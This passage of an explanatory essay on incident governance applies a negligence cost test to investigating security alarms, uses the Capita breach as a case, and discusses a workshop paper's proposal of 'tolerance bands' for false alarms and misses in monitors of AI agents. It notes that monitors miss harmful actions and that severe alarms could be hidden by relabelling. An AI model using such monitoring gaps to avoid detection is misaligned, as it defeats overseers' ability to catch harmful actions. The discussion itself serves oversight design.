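The facts didn't support Capita's defence, but another operator could be right that nobody can investigate every alarm. British data protection law requires companies to choose security measures appropriate to the risk, considering what the measures cost and how likely and severe the harm is. American courts sometimes apply a similar test for negligence, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under that test, a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the probability that the precaution would prevent it.

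Suppose investigating an alarm costs $5, and investigating a real one always prevents the harm. If one in 20 of the alarms a company leaves unread is real, the company should investigate them all whenever the average harm from a real one exceeds $100. If only one in 10,000 is real, the average harm would have to exceed $50,000. Having too many alarms is therefore a poor excuse for leaving them unread when they are fairly likely to be real and the harm could be serious, but a much better excuse for alarms near the bottom of a well-tested ranking.

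The operator needs records from before the incident to make this argument credible. They should include:

- the threshold, who chose it, and the tests and cost estimates behind the choice;
- how many alarms arrived each day and how many the staff on duty could investigate;
- why the operator postponed or dismissed a particular alarm, with the time of the decision.

The law firm Slaughter and May advises companies to measure how long they take to assess and contain high-priority alerts, and report these times to the committee that oversees risk. These reports help only if the company acts on them. Capita's managers received a proposal for improvements and funding in September 2022 and approved it in January 2023, but the security team was still missing its targets in March. A company that knows it is short of staff can make a temporary change, such as disconnecting laptops automatically after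 a high-priority alert.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, proposes a way to set such limits in advance for AI systems. It recommends that operators document "tolerance bands", the ranges of false alarms and misses they will accept. Operators would review their thresholds regularly, perhaps monthly or quarterly, and after major changes such as a new model. They would also log each threshold change and check that it worked.

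The paper suggests no numbers, so each operator would have to choose its own. The company whose agents take a million actions a day might set a band of 2,000 to 6,000 alarms a day and allow at most 50 misses in a test on 200 known harmful actions. Staff would have to investigate a day with 7,000 alarms. They would also have to investigate a day with only 500, because the detector might have stopped working.

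The proposal is weakest on misses, because it asks operators to record the number of "false-negative alerts" when a miss raises no alert. In ordinary use, an operator learns only of the misses that somebody later discovers. These can still be numerous. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Operators therefore need to keep user complaints alongside their alarm records, and an unread complaint can also show that the operator had notice of a problem.

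They would also let operators rank alarms and merge duplicates, as long as outsiders can audit the rules and no rule hides a high-severity alarm or a new type of anomaly. The ban on hiding severe alarms would stop a company from suppressing an alert like the one Capita received, but the company could evade the ban by labelling fewer alarms as severe. An auditor could check for this by comparing the labels before and after each change with the harm that similar events had caused.

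The guidelines have no legal force, and staying within a band wouldn't prove that an operator had been careful, because the operator could choose a band so wide that its detector never left it. A court or regulator would still have to judge whether the band was reasonable, perhaps by comparing it with other operators' bands, as the ICO did with response times. That comparison will be difficult until more operators publish their bands and measure errors in the same way.
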